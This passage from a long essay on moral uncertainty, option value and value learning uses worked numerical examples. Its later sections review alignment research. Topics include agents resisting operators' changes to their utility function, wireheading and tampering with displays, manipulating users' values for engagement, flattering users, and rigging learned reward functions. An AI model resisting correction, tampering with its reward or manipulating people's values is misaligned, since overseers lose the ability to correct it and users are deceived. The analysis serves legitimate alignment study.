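For the same reason, an agent that maximises a function usually has a motive to prevent its replacement (Armstrong 2015, *Motivated Value Selection*). People do sometimes plan for replacement, though. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years, and Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and negotiations over permanent ones started five years later and took another four years. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought recommends similar expiry dates for decisions that nobody yet has the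 wisdom to make, such as what rights to give AI systems.

### What waiting is worth

The town can choose now or spend a year studying the question. Waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 1 on both views, and the study identifies the right view with probability *q*. If the town gives each view a credence of 50%, either choice has an expected value of 5 today. Waiting has an expected value of 10*q* − 1, so it is better when *q* exceeds 0.6. A town that is certain of either view never waits, because it expects 10 from acting now and at most 9 from acting next year.

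Confidence makes waiting less attractive even when it falls short of certainty. If the town has a credence *p* of at least 50% in its favoured view, acting now is worth 10*p*, and waiting wins only when *q* exceeds *p* + 0.1:

| Credence in the favoured view | Value of acting now | Waiting wins if the study's reliability is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Above 60% |
| 70% | 7 | Above 80% |
| 90% | 9 | Never |
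| 100% | 10 | Never |

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to delay a decision. According to *Option value*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, it arises when costs and benefits are uncertain, more information will come in, and delay is possible. A town that is already certain of the costs and benefits doesn't meet the first condition. If a town's study is no better than a coin toss, the town would learn nothing from it, so waiting is worth 4 and acting now is worth 5.

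The cost of 1 is the only reason not to wait. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing:

$$\sum_E P(E)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E) \;\ge\; \max_a EU(a)$$

The right side is the expected utility of the act that looks best now. An agent who sees the evidence can still choose that act, so for each possible *E*, the best act is at least as good. Averaging over the possible evidence gives the inequality. The left side is strictly larger if the evidence has some chance of making another act better. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

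Good's theorem concerns what the agent expects, and the agent may be wrong. If the town believes its study is 80% reliable when it is no better than chance, it expects 7 from waiting but gets 4 on average. The theorem also applies only to agents who maximise expected utility. It covers moral uncertainty if the moral views share a unit and the agent averages them, as with expected choiceworthiness.

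MacAskill and colleagues use the same calculation to work out the value of moral information, which they define as any argument, intuition or experience that should change someone's credence in a fundamental moral claim. In their example, the head of a foundation can give $10 million either to malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or to a campaign for cage-free eggs, which would improve conditions for 380 million hens. She is 99% sure that improving the hens' conditions has no value, and has 1% credence that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On the second view, the campaign is worth 3.8 million healthy years. Its expected value is therefore 38,000 years, which is less than the 100,000 from the nets, so she funds the nets.

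Suppose she first reads the philosophical literature, which she thinks favours the right answer 90% of the time. If it favours the hens, her credence that they matter rises only to 8.3%, but the campaign's expected value rises to about 317,000 years, so she switches. The value of reading depends heavily on how reliable she thinks philosophers are:

| Reliability of the literature | Value of reading it, in years of healthy life |
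|---|---|
| 100% | 37,000 |
| 90% | About 23,000 |
| 75% | About 3,000 |
| 70% | 0 |

Below about 73% she would fund the nets whatever she read, so the information is worth nothing to her. The figures make moral research look like good value for most foundations, which spend almost nothing on it, but they depend on a reliability that nobody has measured. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past research changed one's mind. They credit Tarsney with objecting that frequent changes of mind may instead show overconfidence. They accept that people often react too strongly to new moral arguments, but point out that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

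Moral information can be worth a lot to individuals too. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a student, Sophie, who could become a lawyer and support her relatives or work for a charity abroad. She is 95% sure that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and has 5% credence that they matter equally. The expected value is 660 for law and 595 for the charity. If she could find out for certain which view is right, the expected value of her career would rise to 1,127. She could therefore spend over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics and still do as well in expectation as if she chose now. That is the most time she should be willing to spend, and a few years might teach her most of what she needs.

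### Choosing between menus

So far the value of open options has come from what people expect to learn. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) instead starts with the preference for open options and works backwards. It considers someone who chooses a menu today and one item from it later. If she already knows how she will rank the items, a menu is only as good as its best item, so a menu with both the reservoir and the trust is worth no more than a menu with the better one alone. If she is unsure, she may strictly prefer the menu with both.

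Kreps requires two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as every smaller menu it contains, and if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains it must make no difference either. When the number of items is finite, a complete and transitive ranking of menus that meets both conditions can always be written as

$$V(M) = \sum_s p_s\,\max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

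where each *s* is a possible future taste, $p_s$ is its probability and $u_s$ its utility function. In the town's case the two tastes are the human view and the animal view. A menu with only the reservoir is worth 5, and so is a menu with only the trust, but a menu with both is worth 10 if the town will know the right view when it chooses. So *V* is a fixed function that favours open options without a special bonus for them, and a town that is certain of one view gets nothing from the extra item.

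Kreps's theorem doesn't identify the probabilities, because only the product of $p_s$ and $u_s$ affects the ranking. A 1% credence in a view with stakes of 1,000 leads to the same choices between menus as a 10% credence in a view with stakes of 100. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) uses choices between menus of lotteries, which makes the set of possible future preferences essentially unique. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver) also identifies the probabilities and the stakes by combining someone's choice of menu with how often she later picks each item. Those frequencies can be observed for a repeated choice such as lunch, but not for a decision a town makes only once, such as flooding a valley.

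The same mathematics can describe someone who simply values freedom, and *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* interprets the formula both ways. When the formula describes valuing freedom, each *s* is a respect in which options can be valuable, rather than a taste that someone might turn out to have. A person's choices between menus may therefore not reveal whether they are unsure about morality or think that having a choice is good in itself.

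Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, which matters for ethics because moral learning can go wrong. Suppose delay does no harm in itself, but the council expects developers to bribe its successors, so the later choice will be right only 30% of the time. Keeping both options open is worth 3, while committing to either one today is worth 5. A constitution that forbids torture rules out an option for a similar reason, since its drafters trust their present judgement more than that of a frightened future government.

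### Keeping humanity's options open

Some choices rule out nearly all later options. *The Option Value of Life* treats death as an irreversible choice of this kind, and argues that staying alive can be in a person's interest even if she does not expect it, on balance, to make her life go better. People have made a similar argument for preventing human extinction when it is unclear whether a large future population would be good. If humanity survives, later generations can consider the question and decide against settling space if that would be bad.

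*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that the worst futures are the ones in which nobody can make such a decision. For example, suppose extinction is worth 0, and filling the galaxy with life is worth 10 on a hopeful view and −10 on a view that gives priority to preventing suffering. With equal credence in the two views, survival is worth 5 if people will find out which is right and act on it. If instead nobody is in control and life spreads anyway, in a form worth 2 on the hopeful view and −10 on the other, survival is worth −4. Survival is then better than extinction only if the chance that people stay in control is above 4/9, or about 44%.

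The objection therefore shows that option value depends on someone being able to use the options, not that it is worthless. It is also a reason to improve the chance that people stay in control. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) proposes a goal of this kind called viatopia, a state of society from which people can find their way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests it would have a very low risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral views and reflective ways of making major decisions. He thinks committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

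### Whether a complete ranking can adapt

A utility function over histories is so general that there seems to be nothing left to revise. If someone publishes a decisive argument for animal rights in 2080, the function will already have ranked the histories in which that happens.

Someone who writes a complete ranking of possible histories may rank them wrongly. Suppose a slave owner in 1800 had written one that put histories in which slavery ends below those in which it continues. The ranking would have been complete, but many of its comparisons would have been wrong. An agent that maximised it would have used an abolitionist's argument only to predict what abolitionists would do next.

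The town's learning function also ranks every history, yet it responds to moral arguments because its author included her doubts. A general function can therefore be adaptable but isn't always, and anyone who writes a complete function has to decide in advance what would count as evidence against it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a related distinction between two motives for doing good. One person helps the poor because she wants to, and though she believes this is best, she would continue even if she learned that something else was better. Another wants to do whatever is best, and would switch to the better option. The slave owner's function is like the first person, and the learning function is like the second, as long as the best view is among its candidates.

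Leaving a ranking incomplete is another way to leave room for revision. The economists Kraus and Sagi base a theory of flexibility on preferences that do not yet compare everything, and their theory reduces to a standard one when the agent can rank all future decisions. An incomplete ranking shows where its author was undecided, which may help whoever revises it. But it doesn't show which comparisons its author made confidently and got wrong, as the slave owner probably did with slavery.

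### Ideas nobody has had yet

Suppose the town drove a farming people out of the valley a century ago, and nobody alive has considered whether the town owes their descendants anything. A third option would be to give the valley back. This option scores 4 under both the human and animal views, so someone using either view would not recommend it.

Learning can't help the town if its list of views leaves out restitution. A missing view has a credence of 0, and updating multiplies that 0 by the strength of the evidence, so it stays at 0. Under the formula for menus, adding the option of returning the land doesn't raise the menu's value either, because it isn't the best option on either view. Ahn and Sarver work out what it looks like when an agent completely overlooks a taste that it turns out to have.

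The town could reserve some credence, perhaps 5%, for views that nobody has thought of. If returning the land scores 10 under the unknown view and everything else scores 0, keeping that option open is worth up to 0.5. But an unknown view might equally favour a hospital, a burial ground or leaving the valley alone, and the town can't keep all of these options open forever. Nobody can say how likely a given argument would be if an unknown view were right, so the town also has no principled way to update the 5%.

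Economists have nevertheless used preferences for flexibility to study surprises. Dekel and colleagues report that Kreps reinterpreted his model in 1992 as one of unforeseen contingencies, and Nehring (1999) describes uncertainty about future preferences that reflects "anticipated unforeseen contingencies". People who expect surprises may prefer larger menus even if they don't know what the surprises will be. They don't have to be able to name the tastes in the formula, because the theorem derives those from their choices. But the formula still represents them as if they had coherent beliefs about a definite set of future tastes, so a town can't use it to decide what to do about a moral idea it has never had.

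The function that adds up how far people get what they value doesn't need to change to give futures with restitution higher scores if people come to care about restitution. But it would also give cruel futures higher scores if people came to value cruelty. Replacing the function can also bring in any new idea, good or bad. Replacement can also deal with discoveries that change the list of possible worlds, or put an open-ended procedure for revising morality in the function's place.

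### Future-proof ethics

An alternative to building an adaptable function is to look for one that moral progress would not change. In *Future-proof ethics*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) looks for a way of making decisions that will still look good after much moral progress, whether his own or society's. Common sense has a bad record by this standard, since most people in many societies once accepted slavery and wife-beating.

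His best candidate combines three ideas. Systemization derives verdicts from a few principles that people can examine closely, because intuitions about individual cases are more easily swayed by self-interest, fashion and disgust. Thin utilitarianism gives every benefit and harm a consistent weight, so enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Sentientism holds that every being capable of pleasure and suffering counts. Sentientism makes the function responsive because it defines who matters by a capacity instead of a list. A newly discovered animal or a digital person that could suffer would count without any change to the function.

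Karnofsky cites the record of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, as suggestive evidence. Bentham, who died in 1832, argued for abolishing slavery, for women's equal rights and for decriminalising homosexual acts. Karnofsky accepts that the foresight of some utilitarians doesn't prove that utilitarianism caused it. Other utilitarians were less far-sighted, such as the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who wrote a book attacking John Stuart Mill's case for liberty and the equality of the sexes.

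Karnofsky doesn't fully endorse the system. He balances it against common sense, and applies its utilitarian part only to questions, such as where to donate, on which it doesn't conflict with his commitments to keep his word and not deceive people. This caution seems right, because although deriving everything from a few principles makes those principles easier to examine, one mistaken principle can distort every verdict.

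Many readers objected that moral change need not be progress. They argued that we approve of past changes in values because we hold the values that resulted, and that people in the past would have seen the same changes as decline. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that by progress he means changes that count as improvements, not whatever people believe later. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would conclude if he had learned and reflected more. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill similarly suggests that an antirealist can read "the correct view" as the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection.

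The reply shows that the idea of progress makes sense, but not that we can expect progress. In the town's example, the disagreement is about *q*, the probability that waiting identifies the right view. If moral views merely drift, *q* is 0.5 and the town should not pay to wait. The town also can't measure *q* by asking people afterwards whether their views improved, because they will usually say yes whichever way their views moved.

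Forethought offers several explanations of past moral change that give little reason to expect more progress. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War, because they suited industrial economies, or because trade and the threat of conflict rewarded conformity. The Mormon church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. But Britain pressured many countries into abolishing slavery, so a moral change can be an improvement even if reflection did not cause it.

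Whether a change counts as progress also depends on the measure. A total utilitarian might regret that American families became smaller, since the country would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Anyone who gives animals moral weight has to weigh progress in human rights against factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and killed more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025.

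The most hopeful explanation of past progress is that people who suffered injustice protested, organised and persuaded others. Even if that process is reliable, it can't help beings that can't speak for themselves, including chickens, people who do not yet exist and digital minds designed never to complain. The animals in the valley can't speak for themselves either, so the success of past movements for human rights is weak evidence that another year of study would lead the town to the right view.

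## Choices that change the values they are judged by

A function that scores futures by how far people get what they value does not need rewriting when their values change. But anyone who maximises it can raise the score either by giving people what they already value or by changing their values to match what they get. Whether changing their values counts as success depends on whose values the function uses.

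Suppose a town council will build either a library or an arcade, and the building will last ten years. Residents rate each year with the library at 10 and each year with the arcade at 4. During the first year the council could also run a persuasion campaign, with a one-time penalty of 1 point, after which residents would rate the library at 2 and the arcade at 12.

### Four rules

Let $x_t$ be what happens in year *t*, $r_t$ the ratings people hold in that year, and *T* the last year. Let $r_t^0$ be the ratings they would have held in year *t* if nobody had tried to influence them. Four rules then score the options as follows:

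| Whose values count | Score of a future | Library | Campaign and arcade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | $\sum_t r_1(x_t)$ | 100 | 39 |
| Values at each moment | $\sum_t r_t(x_t)$ | 100 | 111 |
| Final values | $\sum_t r_T(x_t)$ | 100 | 119 |
| Undisturbed values | $\sum_t r_t^0(x_t)$ | 100 | 39 |

An arcade without the campaign scores 40 on every rule. So initial and undisturbed values favour the library, while the other two rules favour persuading people and building the arcade. (This assumes that a 12 after the campaign means as much as a 12 before it, which is the problem of a common unit again.)

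Initial and undisturbed values agree here only because the ratings would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose instead that residents would have come on their own to rate the library 6 and the arcade 8 from the second year. The library then scores 64 by undisturbed values, the arcade 76 and the arcade with a campaign 75, so the council should build the arcade without a campaign. Initial values still favour the library.

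All four rules fit the format of a utility function because each gives a number to every history, so the format doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### How the rules go wrong

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice in a general model where an action can change a person's state of mind as well as the world, and each state of mind has its own scoring function. The paper compares eight rules, including the four above, and presents a case against each.

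In the main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now rates each showing at −100, but one showing would make him a believer who rates later ones at 100. If the system counts his values at each moment, it should convert him whenever it has at least three steps, because the later gains exceed the first loss. If it counts the values he holds after the last step, it should convert him even if it has only one step. The council's campaign is likewise worthwhile if the building lasts at least five years, counting values at each moment, or at least two years, counting the values held in the last year.

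Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the first result for two sets of values and an irreversible change. Suppose the average score after the change, judged by the new values, is higher than the best average possible without the change, judged by the old values. Counting values at each moment then always makes the change the better choice over a long enough period. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time roughly count values in this way. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to counting final values, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

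Judging choices by people's initial values protects them from this kind of manipulation, but it also blocks moral progress. Suppose the voters of a segregated town rate a swimming pool for white residents only at 10 and a pool for everyone at 4. A civil rights campaign would subtract 1 from the value of either pool but change the ratings to 2 and 12. If the town judges its choices by the voters' initial values, it should build the segregated pool and keep it segregated even after every voter has come to oppose segregation.

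The numbers are the same as for the library and the arcade, so no rule based only on these ratings and costs can accept the civil rights campaign and reject the arcade campaign. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. They can retell his story so that the influence seems welcome without changing the mathematics.

An assistant that follows a person's initial values can even end up recommending a change in those values for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Such an assistant should encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, although he would then rate every day of it at −10.

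Using undisturbed values avoids freezing people's views at the start, but it relies on views developing well when left alone. If the segregated town's voters would never have changed their minds without the campaign, this rule also favours the segregated pool. It is unclear, too, what counts as leaving people alone. If an arcade company would have advertised anyway, the residents' "undisturbed" ratings might be a result of its advertising.

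### Limiting influence instead

The other four rules that Carroll and colleagues compare are mostly more cautious. One judges each moment by the values people hold at that moment, but allows only policies that leave those values as they would otherwise have been. This favours the library, but it would also prevent teachers and therapists from doing much of their job. A second, short-sighted rule considers only the next step, judged by present values. It also favours the library, but a website that followed it would fill with clickbait, which attracts readers at first but later makes them trust the site less. A third rule picks one set of values as correct and uses it throughout. This requires somebody to know which set is correct, and following the rule can still change people's values for the worse, as with the poet.

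The last rule is their own proposal. A policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values that people could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the rule excludes any that another one beats on some set of values and at least matches on the rest. If building nothing is worth 0, the options score:

| Option | By present ratings | By ratings after a campaign |
|---|---|---|
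| Library | 100 | 20 |
| Arcade | 40 | 120 |
| Campaign and arcade | 39 | 119 |

All three options pass, but the arcade without a campaign beats the arcade with one on both sets of values. The rule therefore excludes the campaign, though it doesn't determine which building to choose.

A small change makes the result much worse. If the campaign would lead residents to rate the library at −1 a year instead of 2, the library fails the test and the rule selects the arcade. It rejects the library because of values that nobody holds and that would come from a campaign nobody has to run. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes.

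Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that such a rule would probably lead to inaction in many real situations. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people value, and that we should aim to govern this influence. One of their constraints limits how far people's expected values can differ from those under a baseline policy, both at any one time and in total over time. If we measure the difference as the sum of the changes in the two ratings, the arcade campaign causes a difference of 16, so a limit of 10 would prevent it. The same limit would also prevent the civil rights campaign. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing values involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

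Another of their constraints requires people to endorse the result at the end. This would not rule out the arcade campaign, because the residents it persuaded would endorse the result. Their requirement that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate is more promising. It would rule out a campaign that lied about the library but allow one that gave voters accurate information about segregation. It separates the two because it depends on how the persuasion works, which the ratings leave out. But it would still allow a campaign that relied on flattery or catchy songs and made no false claims.

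Another option is to give weight to both earlier and later values. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the council gives initial values a weight of *w* and final values a weight of 1 − *w*. The library scores 100, and the arcade with a campaign scores 119 − 80*w*, so the campaign wins only if *w* is below about 0.24. But a stronger campaign can win even when *w* is higher. If it made people rate the arcade at 100, it would win with any *w* below about 0.94.

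Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Pettigrew's proposal and model a less deliberate kind of influence. A personal assistant keeps updating its picture of what its user values, but the picture is always slightly out of date, and the assistant pulls the user back towards it. Meanwhile social conditions change at a steady speed, and so do the values that suit them. In the simplest version of the model, the user's values end up behind the suitable ones by

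$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\times\text{speed of change}$$

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and *w* is now how quickly the user learns from circumstances. With the default settings of their simulations (α and λ both 0.1, *w* 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. Any constant pull makes the lag longer, although faster updating reduces the effect. The model assumes that some set of values suits each period and that learning moves people towards it. Falling behind is therefore bad by definition, whereas in real life someone who resists a new norm may be right. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary.

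*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI can change what people prefer. In its experiment, participants talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who preferred AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. The shift might reflect a useful discovery, a new habit or both, and we can't tell which from these percentages.

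People's moral choices also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others were less consistent. A designer would want to follow a change that came from reflection but ignore one that came from tiredness. As Keswani and colleagues point out, the choices alone are not enough to tell which kind of change occurred, so neither the earlier nor the later answer is automatically the better guide.

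### When the people change too

In the cases so far, the same people exist before and after the choice. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai considers a machine that can also affect who exists. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. If the machine applies this view by adding up the preferences of everyone who exists in a history, it might kill everybody and create new people who are easier to satisfy.

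Counting only the people alive when the machine makes its decision removes the reason to replace them, but it makes the function change as people are born and die. Suppose today's residents rate the library at 10 a year and an arcade at 4, while the different people who live in the town a century from now will rate the library at 2 and the arcade at 12. If the machine keeps counting whoever is alive, it will eventually replace the library with an arcade. Today's residents would rather keep the library, so by today's function the machine should rewrite itself now to count only them forever. It would then be consistent, but the people who happened to be alive on one arbitrary date would determine the whole future.

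Some readers were less troubled by this because people alive today care about later generations and would want the machine to take them into account. But this helps later generations only as much as people today care about them. Another reader objected that only a badly programmed machine would rewrite itself, since a function that changes over time is different from one fixed at today's date. We could build a machine that judges each year by the people alive in it. That machine would have no reason to fix the list of people, but it would again have a reason to fill the future with people who are easy to please.

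Dai suggests that it might work to include the preferences of past, future and merely possible people, as the economist Robin Hanson's approach tries to do. But this needs a way of weighting those preferences. If every logically possible utility function counts equally, each one cancels out its exact opposite, so no outcome scores higher than any other.

### Why a maximiser protects its function

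Dai's machine rewrites itself because it judges its later decisions by its present function. The same reasoning gives most maximisers a motive to stop anyone else from changing their function. Suppose a machine's function rates the library at 10 a year and the arcade at 4, and its operators want to install one that rates the library at 2 and the arcade at 12. If the machine allows the change, it will later build the arcade, which scores 40 over ten years by its present function, instead of the library, which scores 100. It therefore has reason to prevent the change if doing so lowers its score by less than 60. It only needs to predict what it would do with the new function, and it can do that without an instinct for self-preservation.

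Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would generally try to preserve their goals in this way. Hibbard proved a version of the claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They imagine a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can replace its own function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score:

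| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever function it will have then | Uses it, and scores 1 forever |
| Ignorant | By its present function, without foreseeing that the change would affect its later moves | May or may not use it |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing the effect | Leaves it alone, because it would then play worse chess |

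The hedonistic agent judges its own choices by the rule of values at each moment, and the realistic agent judges them by the rule of initial values. The realistic agent avoids the meaningless perfect score, but it has the same weakness as the town that keeps its segregated pool. If the designers made a mistake in the original function, the agent will resist correction. If they intended it to learn by replacing its function as evidence comes in, it will try to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem covers only changes to the function. A realistic chess program might still tamper with the board display to make it always show a win.

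### Learning values without steering the answer

A machine that is uncertain about its values can treat a moral instruction as evidence about them instead of as a replacement for them. Armstrong shows that this alone does not remove the incentive to interfere. In his example, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, a machine gives a 50% probability to "cake is good" and 50% to "death is good". It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which is right, which would resolve its uncertainty.

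If the machine doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths. Judged by its present 50–50 probabilities, the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and the machine doesn't ask. The mistake is to judge later actions by present probabilities. If the machine instead judges the cake by the values it will have after hearing "cake", and the deaths by those it will have after hearing "death", asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

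A second version gets around this correction. The machine now knows that the programmers would say "cake", but its probabilities stay at 50–50 until it hears them say it. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the machine avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to ask, and would even pay for the chance. Armstrong's solution is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every action *a* and every candidate function *u*,

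$$E\big(P(u \text{ is correct} \mid a)\big) = P(u \text{ is correct})$$

The machine cannot expect any action to move its moral probabilities in a particular direction. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it must already be certain that cake is right, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

Even this fails when a statement mixes facts with values. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. It then expects 1.5, because it will make three of whatever is easy. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the hard one. After hearing this, it could make only one of the right thing, worth 1, so it has a reason not to listen. But the probabilities of cake and death are 50–50 either way, and the condition holds. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact *h*:

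$$E\big(P(u \text{ is correct} \mid h, a)\big) = P(u \text{ is correct} \mid h)$$

A machine that meets this condition, and judges later actions by the values it will have then, seeks moral information only to make better decisions. Good's theorem about free evidence assumes this kind of coherence. But Armstrong doesn't know how to build such a machine in general, and suspects that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

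He also offers a more direct method, which compensates the machine for an approved change of function. When *u* gives way to *v*, the machine's new function is

$$v - E(v \mid \text{change}) + E(u \mid \text{no change})$$

Suppose the machine expects 100 from a library under *u*, or 120 from an arcade under *v*. After the change it scores the arcade at 120 − 120 + 100 = 100, so it neither gains nor loses by the switch. However, before the change it gives no weight to what it will value later. It would ruin the only site for an arcade if doing so made the library better by 0.01. It might also fail to maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

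*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) returns to the learning approach and distinguishes two properties. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to learn, on average, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success is easier as a banker, so that career brings a reward of 10, while being a doctor brings 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If the parents always agree, the choice of parent doesn't affect the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable.

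Even an unriggable process can give a program reason to change its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse its goal so that it scores when its opponent wins. Either way, the goal has a 50% chance of being a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the program should still reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The stricter condition from 2015 rules this out, because the reversal changes the goal whichever way the coin lands.

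In a simulation of the career example, an agent that already knew its mother would say "banker" still walked over to hear her say it. It scored 9.5, but could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When it knew both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the rule of undisturbed values. If we tell a machine to maximise whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If we tell it to maximise the goal that someone would have written if we had never switched the machine on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. In the simulations, agents with such a goal went straight to the correct career when they already knew what the mother would say. But the designers have to define in advance what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. They also have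 to give up changing the learning process later, because one that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

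## Learning the function from human behaviour

An arbitrary ranking of futures with only 30 features would take gigabytes to store, so nobody can write morality out one comparison at a time. But people judge particular cases every day, and their actions reflect their values. Value learning means designing a machine that infers its utility function from these judgments and actions. Armstrong compares this to how children learn values.

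### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that has many candidate utility functions instead of one. It chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid h_0,a)\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

Here $h_0$ is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and $h$ is a complete history of its actions and observations. $P(h\mid h_0,a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent does $a$ next. $u(h)$ is the history's score under the candidate function $u$, and $P(u\mid h)$ is the probability that $u$ is the right function, given everything that happens in $h$. The inner sum scores a history by averaging over the candidates, and the outer sum averages these scores over histories.

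*value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can bring you a sandwich either at work or at home. Suppose one candidate function gives 1 to a delivery at work, the other gives 1 to a delivery at home, and the drone starts with 60% credence in the first. Flying straight to your workplace has an expected utility of 0.6. Phoning you first reduces utility by 0.1 but tells the drone which function is right before it delivers, so it phones, for an expected utility of 0.9.

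The inner sum has the same form as the learning function in the example of the town choosing between a reservoir and a nature trust, and Dewey's agent may also gain by influencing what it learns. $P(u\mid h)$ is the difficult term because the designer has to supply assumptions that Dewey's formula doesn't include. For example, hearing you say "home" is evidence for the second function only if the drone assumes that you say what you want.

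### From conduct to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning: it starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. The simplest methods assume that people always choose the best action, but most people don't. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

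If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always chooses the best option. Suppose she picks tea over coffee on 73% of mornings. The formula implies that β times the difference in utility is about 1. The difference could be 1 with a β of 1, or 10 with a β of 0.1, so we can't tell from her choices whether she has a mild preference that she follows carefully or a strong one that she follows carelessly.

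*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two other flaws in watching people and copying their goals. First, a robot that adopted the goals of someone making coffee would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, these methods treat the person as if she were acting alone, when she might prefer to teach the robot.

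The proposed solution is a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the parameter θ, which determines the reward. Both players know the initial probability of each value of θ, see each other's actions, and receive the human's reward.

In their example, the players make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes that she simply makes whatever is worth most to her now:

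| What the human makes | Value of her items | What the robot infers and makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is somewhere below 0.5, so 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | θ is 0.5, so 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She does better by giving up 0.02 to show the robot that she cares about both. If both players take this teaching into account, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

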